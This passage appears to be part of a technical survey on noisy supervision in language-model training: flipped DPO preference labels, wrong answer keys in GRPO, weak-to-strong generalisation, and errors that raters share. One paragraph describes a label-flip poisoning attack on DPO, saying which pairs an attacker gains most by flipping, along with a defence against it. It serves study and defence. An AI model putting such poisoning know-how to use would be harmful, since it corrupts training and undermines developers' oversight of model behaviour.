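Other methods try to decide which comparisons are wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes several, including one that uses the perplexity difference between the two answers to look for flipped labels. The paper itself proposes learning a weight for each comparison. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's own margin between the answers to treat each pair as clean, flipped or tied. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. Treating ties separately makes sense because in many pairs neither answer is better, and reversing the label would only replace one arbitrary preference with another.

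Some flips may be deliberate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can flip up to K comparisons. In a simplified model, flipping a pair changes its gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker therefore gains most by flipping pairs whose answers' features differ greatly, and a defender can identify these pairs in advance. The paper's defence removes the K pairs with the largest differences without checking whether they were flipped. If none were, this discards what may be the most informative comparisons.

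### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace human raters with a program that compares the model's final answer with a key, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each question several times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

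If the answer key is wrong and one of 16 attempts matches it, that attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, and the other 15, including any that are right, get −0.26. If four attempts match, each gets only 1.73. As with cross-entropy, a rare match to a wrong label is reinforced most strongly. But if no attempt matches, all the advantages are zero and the question has no effect on training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it can't.

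Two studies from 2025 had suggested that this kind of training hardly needs correct answer keys. Shao and colleagues trained a model on answers that were supposedly all wrong. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it came within 5% of a model trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the rewards at random and still saw large gains.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute both. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' dataset and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. Using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems labelled with wrong answers.

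They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned-up set of errors. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with training on correct keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two groups of competition problems. A model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box did at least as well as the one trained on wrong keys, so the latter had learned little from those keys beyond the format.

The wrong answers in this dataset came from the same base model, so they were largely active noise. The model received 149% more reward on the wrong answer keys than on the correct ones, because training mostly rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each problem, the model's solve rate was also up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

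Random numbers as keys did even more damage, pushing accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is surprising because a model's answer should rarely match a random number between 1 and 1,000, so most of these keys should have had no effect. Possibly, the few accidental matches got the very large advantages that GRPO gives to rare successes.

"Destructive" is a strong word for the effect at lower error rates. With 10% of the keys wrong, accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, although Zhu and Kang found no harmless level of noise.

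Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms with half of the answer keys wrong. None improved on plain GRPO by more than two points across all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on clean data. One of the five corrects the rewards for known noise rates, much as loss correction does for preferences, and they gave it the true rates. It assumes each reward flips independently, but a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer on every attempt, so the errors don't average out.

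They similarly object to Lv and colleagues that random flips are a poor model of a fixed answer key. This limits what the earlier result implies for practice, but the result may still be correct for random flips.

The last experiment used errors that people had actually made. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with database queries that answer them. Zhu and Kang rechecked 600 training examples and had to correct 372 (62%). Across five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points over training on the originals. The algorithm that corrects for noise didn't consistently help here either.

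### Letting the model overrule the key

Yang, Zhu and colleagues propose online label refinement, which replaces suspicious keys during training. They found an early-learning phase like the one in image classifiers. When half of the keys were wrong, the model's most common answer at first became more accurate at a similar rate on questions with right and wrong keys, and the questions with wrong keys fell behind later. Their method therefore replaces a question's key with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of attempts has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over previous passes.

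They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks. With inactive noise, the results were as follows.

| Wrong keys | GRPO | With label refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% |

At 50% noise, the method reversed the entire loss caused by the extra wrong keys. But inactive keys are the easier case, because they don't reward a wrong answer that could compete with the right one. With active noise, the average gain across all noise rates was 3.9 points, about the same as with inactive noise.

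The supporting theorem assumes the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong key. This may not hold for keys like those in Zhu and Kang's dataset, which came from the model's own mistakes. If a model's most common answer is wrong and matches the key, the method leaves the error in place. If the key is right and the model grows steadily more confident of a wrong answer, the method replaces a good label with a bad one.

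### Strong students of weak teachers

Developers may one day need to supervise models on tasks that no human can judge reliably. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by fine-tuning GPT-4 (the student) on labels from a much weaker model, GPT-2 (the teacher). The student usually became more accurate than the teacher, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. Wu and Sahai (2025) report in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that, on standard language benchmarks, the student recovered most of the performance it would have reached with human labels, but it did less well on chess puzzles and reward modelling. Sometimes the student learned to imitate the teacher's errors.

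Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss to discourage imitation. It gives the student its own most likely answer as a second target. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 90% and the teacher's label is B. With equal weights, the combined target is half A and half B, and the push towards B falls from 0.9 to 0.4. When the label agrees with the student, the target stays the same. Like iterative data smoothing, the confidence loss helps only where the student's own answer is better than the label.

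Whether overfitting harms the student also depends on how much data the teacher labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) presents a small example in which each input contains random noise and either an easy clue to its class, a hard clue or both. The teacher, a linear network, learns only the easy clue. It guesses on the 30% of inputs that have only the hard clue, so its accuracy is 85%. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both clues.

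With 75 examples, the student fitted every label, but its accuracy on new inputs stayed close to the teacher's. With 2,000 examples, it overfitted benignly and became more accurate than the teacher. With 20,000, it was almost perfectly accurate on new inputs early in training, while still disagreeing with the teacher's wrong labels. Further training raised its agreement with those labels and lowered its accuracy.

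The student can learn the hard clue because some inputs also contain an easy clue, and the teacher labels those correctly. About three quarters of the inputs that contain a hard clue therefore have the right label. With 20,000 examples, the student learns both clues quickly. As in image classifiers, the wrong labels then dominate the gradient, and because they fall on inputs with only the hard clue, the student starts to unlearn that clue. Oh and colleagues prove that the early phase occurs, but they show the later decline only empirically.

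More data is therefore not always safer if training continues to the end. The dataset sizes at which the outcome changes depend on how strong the clues are, so they are little help in predicting results on other tasks. A similar test on altered handwritten digits was inconclusive because results varied by up to four points between runs. In that test, the student did worse than the teacher with 500 examples and gained most with 1,000 to 1,500.

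Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove more generally that the student's expected loss can be lower than the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training minimises that disagreement, and if it reaches zero, the student can't improve on the teacher. They prove a similar bound for calibration, so a student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher becomes overconfident as well.

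Developers can also discard labels that the teacher is unsure of. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, answer each mathematics question ten times, and kept only the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. The 70-billion-parameter student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.2% to 80.3%.

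Filtering tends to remove hard questions, because the teacher is more often unsure about them. On another dataset, stricter filtering lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Shi and colleagues therefore had the improved student answer the discarded questions and added its most consistent answers to the training set, which raised its score on GSM8K to 81.5%. The same model scored about a point lower after training on the correct answers, so those answers can't have been the best possible training data. The written solutions may matter as well as the final answers.

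### Errors that raters share

Filtering by agreement removes errors that a teacher makes inconsistently but keeps those it makes every time. Filtering human judgments has the same limitation. Suppose that in one kind of case, 60% of judgments favour a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. As with the memos labelled "letter", no loss can identify the right answer from these labels alone, because they would look the same if the confident answer were better.

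If each rater independently errs with a probability of 60%, hiring more raters makes the majority label less accurate. The majority of 11 raters is wrong 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters is wrong 98% of the time. Someone who knew the error rate could put e = 0.6 into the formula for loss correction, which would give weights of −2 and 3 and reverse the preference. But no one can tell from the labels whether e is 0.6 or 0.4.

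Using several supervisors doesn't solve this either. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that disagreement between supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not the error they share. They construct two situations with the same inputs and the same labels from each of two supervisors. In one, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor, and in the other it does worse. Without any correct labels, no method can tell the two situations apart, however much unlabelled data it has.

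Li and Cai also prove that, at least for linear students, the number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors can be modest. This number depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student. A rough calculation suggests that a small sample may also be enough to detect errors by human raters. If experts rechecked 100 comparisons of the kind described above, they would estimate the raters' error rate at about 60%, give or take 10 points, which is enough to show that the majority is usually wrong. But the developer would have to examine these comparisons separately, because the many correct judgments in a random sample of all comparisons would hide the problem.
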